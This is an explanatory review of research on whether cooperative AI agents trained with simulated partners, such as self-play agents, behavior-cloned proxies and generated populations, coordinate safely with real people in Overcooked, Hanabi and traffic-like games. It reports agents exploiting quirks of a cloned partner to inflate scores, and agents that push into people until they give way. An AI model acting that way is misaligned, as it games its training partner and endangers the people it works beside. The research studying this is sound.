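# Does safe behavior learned with simulated human partners transfer to real people?

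## The question and the ideas it depends on

Developers of AI agents that work alongside people, such as driverless cars, assistive robots and chat assistants, often train and test them with simulated people, because recruiting real people is slow and expensive and a half-trained robot can hurt them. But an agent may learn habits that keep its simulated partners safe and don't protect a real person who behaves differently.

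*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. They pass if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, but if one goes right and the other left, they end up on the same side of the corridor and crash. A robot trained only with copies of itself will settle on one side at random, since either works perfectly in training. When robots from two separate training runs are paired, half the time they will have settled on different sides and will crash. Slowing down depends much less on what the other robot does, but training gives a robot no reason to prefer it when swerving has never failed.

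The crash rate of one half was calculated for an imagined case. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, simulated a similar one. Ten simulated drivers crossed a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another driver. Across 20 training runs, the drivers in each run all came to drive on the same side, left in some runs and right in others. A driver moved into traffic that kept to the opposite side scored much lower. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that self-driving cars trained in a virtual world could likewise avoid each other there and still drive on the wrong side of the road in the society they enter. Newer systems still face this problem. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, include a narrow tunnel among their tests because it isolates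 the problem of breaking a tie, which they say has already appeared in deployed driving systems such as Waymo's.

### Policies, returns and conventions

Researchers usually model such a task as a two-player cooperative game. The game has a set of states (where everyone and everything is), a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the chance of each next state, and one reward that both players share. A policy, written π, is a player's complete rule of behavior: given what the player has seen so far, it assigns a probability to each action. The return is the total reward the team earns in one episode, that is, one run of the game from the first step to the last step T. For a pair of policies, the average return is

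J(π₁, π₂) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T],

where Rₜ is the shared reward at step t and E is the average over everything random in the game and in the players' choices.

A best response to a partner with policy π₂ is the policy π₁ that maximizes their average return, J(π₁, π₂). Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself, so it searches for a policy π with a high J(π, π). Cross-play pairs policies from separate training runs and measures J(π, π′). Self-play and cross-play returns can differ widely. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents had to spread out to four different destinations on a small grid. Ordinary self-play agents averaged a return of 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs. Four destinations can be divided among four agents in 24 ways, and agents from different runs had learned different divisions.

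A convention is a habit of coordination that works only if both sides follow it. If all cars drive on the right, for example, drivers can avoid each other without knowing where anyone is going (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026, *ConventionPlay*). In game theory, a convention is one of several equilibria, which are sets of policies where each policy is a best response to the others. Two conventions are incompatible if a player following one is not in equilibrium with a partner following the other. Even a small task can have many incompatible conventions. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, a speaker names one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages.

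A proxy is a simulated partner that stands in for a person in training or testing. Some proxies copy recorded human play by supervised learning (behavior cloning), and others come from populations of varied artificial partners. Either way, training against a proxy pushes the agent toward a best response to that proxy. How well that response works with a person depends on how the person's behavior differs from the proxy's, and on whether it differs in situations where the agent relies on its partner.

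Safety needs its own measure. A safety event is a countable harm or breach, such as a collision, and C(π₁, π₂) is the average number of safety events in an episode. J and C describe the same pair of players, but training raises J, and C affects training only to the extent that the designer's reward penalizes each event. In the traffic game, a player lost 5 points for a crash and earned 1 for a goal, so a policy that reached six more goals but had one more crash would have had a higher return.

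### Why a partner's mistake hurts more in a shared task

Self-play has produced agents that beat champions at Go without needing to practise with people first. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small decision trees to explain why this success might not carry over to teamwork. In both trees, the agent moves left or right, and then the person does.

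In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent plans for the worst and goes right, where the person's best reply would leave it with 3. The person mistakenly picks the other reply, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both want the same payoff to be high. The agent goes left because the best reply there gives them both 8. The person again picks the other reply, and they both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

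The agent's planned payoff is a guaranteed minimum in the competitive game, but in the cooperative game, if the agent assumes a perfect partner, it is the best possible outcome. Let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff when the agent does a and the person does b. In the competitive game, the agent picks a to maximize the minimum of u over b, so it gets at least 3 however the person replies. In the cooperative game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner maximizes u over a and b together, so an unexpected action by the person can't raise its payoff above 8.

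A better estimate of how often the person errs can change which move is best. If the person errs with probability p, going left in the cooperative tree is worth 8 − 7p on average. If going right were always worth 4, for example, going left would be better only when p was below 4/7. An agent trained with perfect partners has in effect learned that p is zero.

The trees are illustrations, with payoffs chosen to make the point. The word "mistake" is slightly unfair, because a person who steps left in the corridor is just following a different convention, though the robot's plan fails just as badly. AI-human teams have done well at video games such as Dota, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that this may reflect the AI's individual skill more than coordination with its teammates.

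### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the later evidence comes from two games. Carroll and colleagues built one of them, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, to test their argument. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The team tries to serve as much soup as possible in the time allowed, which was 400 steps in the original experiments.

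The five standard kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job. Coordination Ring is a loop, so the cooks have to agree on which direction to walk. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, cooks do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it. The scoring doesn't penalize collisions, so bumping into a partner only wastes the team's time.

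Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. The team builds five piles, one for each suit, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one suit or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a pile earns a token back. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, at most 25. Three wrongly played cards end the game, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) scores the team 0 when this happens.

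Because hints are scarce, good players use conventions to read more into them than they literally convey. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned in training to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. No person would understand that straight away. Hanabi is a good test of conventions but tests little about physical safety. The closest it has to a safety event is a misplayed card, which the scoring rules already penalize.

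### Two kinds of unfamiliar partner

Research on cooperating with strangers goes by two names, and the difference matters when the stranger is a person. One is ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates of any origin. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists its assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and everyone shares a goal, though some may have other goals too.

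*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term zero-shot coordination for cooperation between partners who have never met. In the strict version that Treutlein and colleagues analyze, the developers of both agents may agree on a training method but on nothing specific to the game. They then train their agents separately, and the agents first meet in the test.

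Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork can require different choices, as in a game where two players each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score 0. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. In zero-shot coordination, the best choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both players can single out without talking. In ad hoc teamwork with partners trained by self-play, that choice scores 0 because the partners never pull the 0.9 lever, and the best an agent can do is guess among the other nine.

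Human partners aren't produced by the agent's training method, so working with them is strictly ad hoc teamwork, and Dizdarević and colleagues treat it that way. Other papers use "zero-shot" more loosely to include first meetings with people. Scores in Hanabi suggest that the distinction matters in practice. In figures that Siu and colleagues collected from earlier work, an agent trained with Hu and colleagues' other-play method averaged 24.1 with copies of itself, 22.5 in cross-play and 15.8 with people. The exact size of the drop with people is uncertain because test conditions varied and few people took part, but very little of it showed up in cross-play.

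Language models can also fail to coordinate safely with unfamiliar partners, even though they have read so much about how people behave. Hayler and colleagues tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal for free with a light, but the light has no agreed meaning, so a signal to a stranger is worth about 0 on average. She can also pay 5 to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a net 5. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that the code was arbitrary but still used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 read the same light as the dog and called that natural. More capable models were not reliably better. Two small models found the safe policy of removing the wall, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often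 than GPT-5.2.

### Score, safety and predictability

When an agent moves from simulated partners to real people, its team's score may fall, unsafe events may become more frequent, and people may be unable to predict what it will do next. One of these can happen without the others, but most studies measure only the score. Sriraman and colleagues define compatible partners by return alone. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that rigid conventions can be a safety risk when people cannot adapt to them, yet they rank agents in their benchmark by mean and median score.

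Carroll and colleagues' experiment shows that a score can leave out collisions. In Coordination Ring, their self-play agents usually relied on everyone circling in the same direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents often ran into them, and kept doing so until the person gave way. This observation is informal, because the study of 60 people measured only reward. The score also depended partly on people's willingness to give way. Collisions are harmless in a game, but if the agent were a heavy robot, the collisions before the person learned to keep clear would matter more than the score.

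An agent can also be more predictable without scoring higher. Siu and colleagues had 29 people play Hanabi with a rule-based agent and with the other-play agent. The scores did not differ detectably, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and rated it better on nearly every question, including those on trust and on whether they understood its intentions. In a larger experiment by the same group, with 241 participants, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of their AI teammates with measures that need no human player, including the agents' task performance, to look for properties that make people rate a teammate better or worse. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes an Overcooked agent that always circled one layout counterclockwise.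 People found it easy to anticipate and rated it well, which the paper attributes to a misconception. Their ratings may still be reasonable with respect to safety, since a person who knows where the agent is going can stay out of its way.

Kang and colleagues also counted collisions, which few teams do. Forty people played one-minute rounds of Overcooked with agents trained by different methods, and the agent with the best scores also had the fewest collisions per delivery. That is encouraging, but dividing by deliveries makes fast agents look safer. An agent that makes ten deliveries with ten collisions has half the collision rate of one that makes five deliveries with ten collisions, even though the person was hit just as often. Kang and colleagues also tested their agents with proxies trained on human play, but they report only the score for those games. Without a collision rate for the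 proxies, we can't tell whether the agents were more dangerous with real partners.

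## Partners copied from human play

One way to simulate a person is to record people playing together and train a policy to imitate them. Much of the later work in Overcooked and Hanabi builds on a procedure that Carroll and colleagues used in the study that introduced the Overcooked kitchens.

### From recordings to a trained agent

Carroll and colleagues first recruited pairs of people to play together on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They threw out games that stopped early and games whose score one person could roughly have reached alone. That left 12 games for Forced Coordination and 15 to 17 for each of the other kitchens. Each game lasted about 1,200 time steps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) reused their code and kept 28 to 31 games for each of four new kitchens.

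The next step is behavior cloning. Each game yields two sequences of situations and actions, one per player. A neural network with parameters θ takes in a situation s and gives each possible action a a probability π_θ(a | s). Training adjusts θ to make the cross-entropy small:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where the sum runs over all N recorded moves and aᵢ is what the person did in situation sᵢ. If the network gave the person's move a probability of 0.5, that move adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave the move only 0.01, it adds 4.6. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the team delivers soup or whether the cooks collide, so a clone can predict most moves well and still get wrong the few that matter for safety.

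Because there were so few games to learn from, Carroll and colleagues gave the network 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. The clones still got stuck sometimes. Two of them would walk into each other repeatedly, because a clone's action depends only on the current situation and not on what it just tried. The researchers made each clone take a random action once it had stood in the same place for three steps. Mistakes can also compound, because one wrong move can put a clone in a situation that no recorded player faced. There is a theoretical bound on how fast these mistakes compound.

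The researchers then freeze the clone and treat it as part of the kitchen. If T(s′ | s, a, b) is the chance that the game moves from s to s′ when the agent does a and its partner does b, then the agent faces

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_θ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

Training an agent to play with the clone is a single-player problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the agent's best response. But agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook well, because the clone earned the reward for them. In four of the five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues therefore started by training the agent with a copy of itself, then gradually replaced the copy with the clone. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, neither cook can score alone, so the agent trained with the clone throughout.

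### Testing with a second clone

An agent that has practised with a clone should do well with that clone, so the test needs a different partner. Carroll and colleagues randomly split each kitchen's recordings into two halves and trained a clone on each, one for training the agent and one for testing it. They also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test clone. The gap between the two agents' scores measures how much practising with an inaccurate copy lowers an agent's score.

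Agents trained through self-play or in a population of three scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the test clone, both struggled even to match the score of a clone playing in their place. The clone-trained agent scored higher and came closer to the gold standard. These scores count soups, so they measure performance, not safety. The test was also fairly easy, since both clones came from the same pool of players and the same training method. Carroll and colleagues say the training clone was in all likelihood closer to the test clone than to a real person.

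The researchers also tested agents that plan ahead instead of learning by trial and error, though only in two kitchens because planning took so much computation. A planner that assumed a perfect partner did badly with the test clone, partly because the clone moved much more slowly than the plan required. A planner given an exact model of the test clone did well. But a planner that used the training clone as its model could do much worse than one with no model of people. To keep the computation manageable, every player in these tests always took its most likely action. The planner and the clone could then get stuck in a loop until the game ended, scoring little or nothing. A person would probably have tried something else after a few seconds, so the size of this failure is due in large part to how the test was set up. The result still shows that an approximately correct model can do harm when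 the agent treats it as exact.

### The same kitchens with real people

Sixty people recruited on Mechanical Turk then played all five kitchens, each with either the self-play agent, the population agent or the clone-trained agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant against the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01), but weaker than in simulation.

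Carroll and colleagues show the scores for each kitchen as bars without printed numbers and relate them to the quality of the clones. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the clones were good models of people, and people paired with the clone-trained agent scored higher than pairs of people. The same was true from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. From the other position, training had gone badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones were very poor models of people, and the agent did less well. A reviewer of the paper noted that the error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens.

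Before this analysis, the researchers removed 41 of at most 300 games. In many of them, people had stopped trying to cook and were getting in the agent's way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06). Excluding them makes sense in a study of teamwork, but they would be among the most useful games in a study of safety, because a robot must also avoid hitting people who step in front of it to see what happens.

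Some evidence suggests that the clone-trained agent was not especially careful. When carrying onions, it adapted to the route people chose, but when taking a dish to collect soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was standing in the way. Carroll and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is that the reward included no penalty for collisions. The rule for unsticking clones may also have contributed, because a blocked clone soon moves at random, which often clears the way for an agent that keeps pushing.

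After the study with people, the team improved the agents' training settings and reran only the simulations. The published simulation results therefore come from slightly different agents from the ones people played with, so the difference between those results and the results with people isn't a clean measure of the return gap.

The clones may have helped because they were erratic rather than because they resembled people. An agent that practises with an erratic partner sees more situations and may cope better with any partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the population agents should also have gained from variety, but didn't. However, a population of three isn't very varied, and they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

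### What an agent can exploit in a clone

A clone learns how to respond to ordinary moves from its training data, but its response to a move that people almost never make is close to arbitrary. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent training against the clone with reinforcement learning tries an enormous number of moves, and some strange ones will happen to make the clone play slightly better. The agent keeps those moves, but they confuse a real partner, who may give up on the game.

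Hu and colleagues' Hanabi scores are consistent with this. They trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. Two copies of the clone playing together averaged 19.72 points out of 25. A best-response agent averaged 23.19 with the clone, which Hu and colleagues considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner. The same agent averaged 16.73 with 56 people of mixed skill, who each played one game. That is a return gap of about −6.5 points, although some of it may come from differences between these people and the players in the data.

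Their remedy makes unusual moves expensive. During training, the agent picks the action that maximizes

Q(a) + λ log π_BC(a),

where Q(a) is the number of points it expects after action a, π_BC(a) is the probability that the clone of human play would do the same, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 0.1. With that value, a move that people make 1% of the time has to be worth about 0.4 points more than one they make half the time. Hu and colleagues also trained the agent with stronger simulated partners of several skill levels, and had it search ahead during real games to avoid serious blunders.

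With the 56 testers, the improved agent averaged 17.18, not significantly better than the plain best response. Human experts averaged only 14.54 with the same testers, so both agents were decent partners by human standards. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents, over more than 100 games with each. They averaged 22.23 with the improved agent and 21.21 with the plain one (p = .097). This suggests that the penalty helps with real people, but the evidence is not strong and concerns only scores.

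### Repairing clones with reinforcement learning

A clone may also be a poor player, which matters when it stands in for a person in a test. Dizdarević and colleagues found this when they built human proxies for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a public benchmark for Hanabi. They had 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, with an average score of 23.09. Two copies of a clone trained on these games averaged only 19 to 20 points playing together, and scored 0 in 11% or 18% of games, depending on the clone. With three players, clones scored 0 in about 71% of games.

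Hu and colleagues' clone, by contrast, scored higher than the people it copied, averaging almost 4 points more than the 15.88 average in its training games. They attribute this partly to having the clone always take its most likely action, which removes occasional slips. A clone can therefore be clumsier or more careful than the people it copies, and anyone using one in a safety test would need to know which.

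Dizdarević and colleagues repaired their clones by letting them practise in self-play with a penalty for leaving human style. The proxy starts as an exact copy of the clone and then minimizes

L = (1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP).

L_RL is the usual loss for reinforcement learning, which falls as the team scores more. The other term compares the clone π_BC with the proxy π_HP in each situation:

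D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP) = Σ_a π_BC(a) log [π_BC(a) / π_HP(a)].

The penalty is zero when the clone and the proxy give every action the same probability. If the clone chooses evenly between two hints and the proxy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.51. At 99% and 1%, it is 1.61, and if the proxy never gave one of the hints, it would be infinite. The proxy can therefore improve its play, but the penalty is large if it stops doing something that people often do.

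With λ at 0.3 and 0.2, the two proxies for two-player games averaged 22.55 and 22.97 with copies of themselves, and at most one game in a thousand ended in 0. In a separate experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues varied λ and played 5,000 games at each setting:

| λ | Perfect games | Games scoring 0 | Human moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57% |
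| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

Without the penalty, the proxy learned to play competently but no longer like a human, and it coordinated badly with the original clone. With a heavy penalty, it predicted people best but also failed most often. The penalty weight λ therefore partly determines how often the proxy fails. A value around 0.2 is sensible for a benchmark of scores. For a safety test, the proxy would have to fail as often as real people do, a rate that neither the score nor the prediction accuracy provides.

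### Checking that the proxies are human-like

Dizdarević and colleagues paired the finished proxies with the original clones, and these pairs scored well above two clones playing together. They also had the proxies predict people's moves in games held back from training. The two-player proxies got 63% right, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they started from, and the person's move was among their two most likely choices 82% of the time. When a hint was possible, people gave one on 47% of turns and the proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played. The researchers went through one game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the players' conventions.

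None of the checks used a live human partner. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation requires play with people, and leave it for future work. Each check also has its own limit. The proxies were built from the clones, so playing well with them is weak evidence that the proxies play like people. The held-back games show what people do with other people, but a tested agent may create situations that never come up between people. The hint averages would be the same even if a proxy gave the right number of hints with the wrong meanings.

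The benchmark lets other researchers play 1,000 two-player games with the proxies, which stay on a private server so that nobody can train against them. Its first results were:

| Agent | Human data used | Mean score with the proxies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone | small public set | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 |
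| Clone repaired with the penalty | small public set | 12.76 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | description in words | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 |
| Clone | small public set | 2.12 |
| Best response to a clone | full private set | 22.59 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to take past moves only at face value, then adds levels of interpretation. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play partners. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, played only 100 games. The proxies average 22.76 when they play together. The best response trained on the full data almost matches that, but it had an advantage because its training partner was cloned from the same games that the proxies copy. When trained on only the small public set, the same method did worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human data.

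Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) have since done better in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They had language models write a Hanabi policy as a computer program from a description of the players' conventions, then trained an agent by self-play while encouraging it to stay close to the program's moves. The agent scored highest with the proxies among the methods they compared.

### Whose play the proxies copy

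The human games used to build these proxies all come from one online community, whose members follow the H-Group conventions, a published system for reading extra meaning into hints. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the games are still varied enough, because players learn the system in stages and mix its techniques. But an agent's success with the proxies is evidence only that it can play well with people who learned that system, and only if the proxies copy those people well.

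Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much these players depend on their conventions. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In the challenge's public games, plays failed about 28 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. A partner who did not know the conventions could not have known that many of those cards were safe to play. They also found that the public games had been selected for high scores. Those games averaged about 23.4, against 18.5 in a wider sample from the same website, and even the wider sample reflects "taught play, not typical human play."

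In Hu and colleagues' experiment, experts averaged 23.14 with other experts but only 9.12 with beginners, who did not share their system. Beginners did better with the two AI agents, averaging 14.5 to 14.8. Hu and colleagues think this may be because the agents' training data came from a broader mix of players.

The data lacks much of the poor play that a safety test would most need. The lowest score in the 101,096 games is 1, so the players lost none of them by misplaying three cards. Carroll and colleagues also discarded their weakest recordings. Both choices are reasonable for building competent partners, but they remove examples of people at their worst, when accidents may be more likely.

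### People adapt and a fixed clone doesn't

Carroll and colleagues suspect that their clone-trained agent's advantage over the self-play agent shrank with real people because people learn. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when its partner was standing in the way. People noticed this during the game and kept clear. The clone used for testing couldn't learn, so the self-play agent did worse in simulation than with people. The clone-trained agent gained less from people's learning because its behavior was easier to get used to. It also couldn't learn to take advantage of human adaptation, since its training partner never adapted.

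The same problem applies to collisions. Suppose a robot pushes through a narrow space and a clone fails to step aside in 70% of encounters. In ten encounters, the clone is hit seven times on average. A person might start at the same 70% but halve the risk with each encounter, for a total of about 1.4 hits. The transfer gap is then −5.6 collisions per ten encounters. The simulation overestimated the collisions, even though the clone's risk was exactly right for the first encounter. Learning can also increase the risk. A person who finds that a robot always stops may start walking in front of it without looking, and a clone made from recordings of people interacting with each other would never do that.

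Dizdarević and colleagues address part of this objection by giving their proxies a memory of the current game, so a proxy with fixed parameters can still change its behavior when its partner does something unexpected. This improves on the Overcooked clones, which responded only to the current situation. But the proxies learned how to react from games between people who shared conventions and from practice with themselves. Their reaction to an unfamiliar agent is extrapolated from that experience, and they keep no memory of the agent from one game to the next. People do remember an agent across games, and in the *CooT* (2025) study, participants played eight rounds of Overcooked in a row with each agent, which gave them time to get used to it.

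Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording new games between people and the current agent and retraining the clone on them. The clone would then imitate some of the ways people respond to that agent. But retraining the agent changes what people have to adapt to, so new games would have to be recorded each time, and each round would pair people with an agent whose safety with them is still unknown.

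## Partners generated without copying people

Many newer methods for training cooperative agents use no human data. Instead, during training they vary the agent's partners, the labels on its actions, the task, or the partner's handicaps. Developers hope this variation is broad enough to include how a real person will behave.

### Populations of partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play, which later studies often use as a baseline. They first trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, each from a different random starting network, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before any training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. These versions stand for people of different skill. The researchers then froze all 96 policies, μ₁ to μ₉₆, and trained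 a new agent to do well with them on average:

max over π of (1/96) Σ J(π, μᵢ).

The partners are frozen, so only the agent adapts. If they kept learning, they could adapt to the agent too, and the whole group would tend to drift toward one way of playing. The agent's network retains information from the current game, so it can in principle detect which way its partner circles the kitchen and go the same way.

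Training with early versions of the partners made a large difference. Without them, the agent's deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a clone of human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. Varying the partners' network design as well brought no further gain. The drop with the clone is more informative than the drop with untrained partners, which is unsurprising because the full method trains on partners just like them. However, Strouse and colleagues built the clone from only about two and a half games per kitchen.

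Fictitious co-play prepares an agent for people only if their inexperience somewhat resembles a network's. An untrained network acts more or less at random, while a person new to the game knows what a pot is for but may stand still looking for the right key or walk confidently to the wrong counter. The agent still gets practice working around a partner who doesn't help and gets in the way.

Even 96 policies leave gaps. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill them with a learned generator of partners, in a method called GAMMA. The generator is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder q reads a recorded game τ and summarizes how one player behaved as a short list of numbers, z. The decoder p takes z and what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training makes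 this loss small:

L = −E[Σ log p(aₜ | z, history)] + β D_KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is the behavior-cloning loss with z as an extra input. The second keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution, so that a z drawn at random should give a plausible partner. The researchers draw a new z for each episode and train the agent to maximize E[J(π, μ_z)], its average return over the generated partners μ_z.

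The recorded games can come from simulated agents, people, or both. When human games are scarce, Liang and colleagues train the generator mostly on simulated play, encode the few human games as values of z, and draw new partners from a normal distribution centered on the average of those values. The agent then trains mostly with partners whose z is close to that of people. For example, if z is a single number and people average 1.5, the standard normal distribution would produce a value above 1 only 16% of the time, while the shifted one would do so 69% of the time.

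Liang and colleagues offer a two-dimensional map of the z values as evidence of coverage. The generated partners cover a larger area of the map than the agents they came from, but a partner from a gap in the map may not play like any real person. If half the recorded cooks circle clockwise and half counterclockwise, a z between the two groups might produce a cook who hesitates between the two directions. Training with that cook could still be useful, but the map doesn't show whether people hesitate in the same way.

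As the agent improves, it already plays well with more of the randomly drawn partners. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, train an adversary to search for difficult ones. An adversary that only minimized the agent's return would choose partners that sabotage the shared task. Earlier researchers had trained partners to score well with copies of themselves and badly with others, but those partners could learn a secret signal and sabotage anyone who didn't give it.

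Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT, makes two changes. It freezes a generator trained on cooperative games, so the adversary can choose z but can't teach the generator new tricks. It also rewards the adversary for regret:

Regret(μ, π) = J(μ, μ) − J(μ, π).

Regret is the partner's return with a copy of itself minus its return with the agent. Suppose a saboteur scores 0 with both, and another partner scores 200 with its copy and 60 with the agent. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return would choose the saboteur. One that maximizes regret would choose the other partner, whose regret is 140 because it can cooperate but the agent hasn't learned to cooperate with it.

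Using regret to find partners has a drawback for safety. When returns can't be negative, as in Overcooked, the regret a partner produces can't exceed its score with a copy of itself. A clumsy partner that scores 20 with its copy produces at most 20 points of regret, even if the agent runs into it constantly. The search therefore favors skilled partners with unfamiliar habits over confused ones, but confused people may be the most likely to get hurt.

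### Removing arbitrary conventions

Other researchers try to stop the agent from learning any convention that a stranger couldn't work out. The method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabeling a game's states, observations and actions that leave the game itself unchanged. Hanabi's five suits are interchangeable, for example, which gives 120 possible relabelings. Its numbers are not, because players must build each pile in order. Other-play trains the agent with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled by a random symmetry φ:

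max over π of E[J(π, φ(π))].

In practice, each player sees its own shuffled version of the same game, and ordinary self-play training does the rest.

The corridor where two robots meet head-on has one such symmetry, swapping left and right. Suppose that the robots score 1 for passing at full speed, −5 for crashing, and 0.5 if either slows down. A robot that always swerves right scores 1 with a copy of itself. Other-play swaps left and right for the copy half the time, which makes it swerve left and crash, so the average score is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. The swap doesn't affect slowing down, which still scores 0.5, so other-play favors slowing down.

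That choice depends on the penalty for crashing. If crashing carried no penalty and the reward for slowing down were only 0.4, swerving would average 0.5, and other-play would produce a policy that crashes half the time. Other-play keeps the agent from depending on an arbitrary agreement, but it makes the agent careful only if the reward favors caution.

Other-play also assumes that the agent and its partner share no customs. Where people keep right, a robot that kept right would usually be fine, but other-play rules this out because the structure of the game doesn't distinguish right from left. People often coordinate through such shared associations, which game theorists call focal points, and the paper deliberately leaves them out.

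The designer also has to supply the symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Even with the full list, some arbitrary choices remain. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two levers and two rounds, in which players lose a point whenever they pull different levers. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule is optimal under other-play, but a player who repeats will always fail to match one who switches.

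Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, avoid the need for symmetries by changing how the agent interprets its partner's past moves. The agent assumes that a simple baseline policy, π₀, chose all the moves so far, and that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. It prefers actions with a high value of

Q(a | h) = Σ_s B₀(s | h) [R(s, a) + V₁(s′)].

Here B₀(s | h) is the probability that the true state is s, given the history h and the assumption that π₀ chose the past moves. R is the immediate reward, and V₁ is the expected return from the next state s′ if everyone follows π₁. When π₀ is random, the agent reads no hidden meaning into past moves. For example, from a Hanabi hint that a card is green, it learns only the card's color, not whether the card is safe to play.

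The cat-or-dog guessing game with Alice and Bob comes from this paper. In the original version, Alice can also quit for 1 point, and Bob for 0.5. If Bob reads no meaning into the light, he quits, so signaling earns only 0.5, less than the 1 point for Alice quitting or the net 5 for removing the barrier. Off-belief agents learned to remove the barrier and earned 5 even with agents from other training runs. Self-play agents used the light and got 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes matched.

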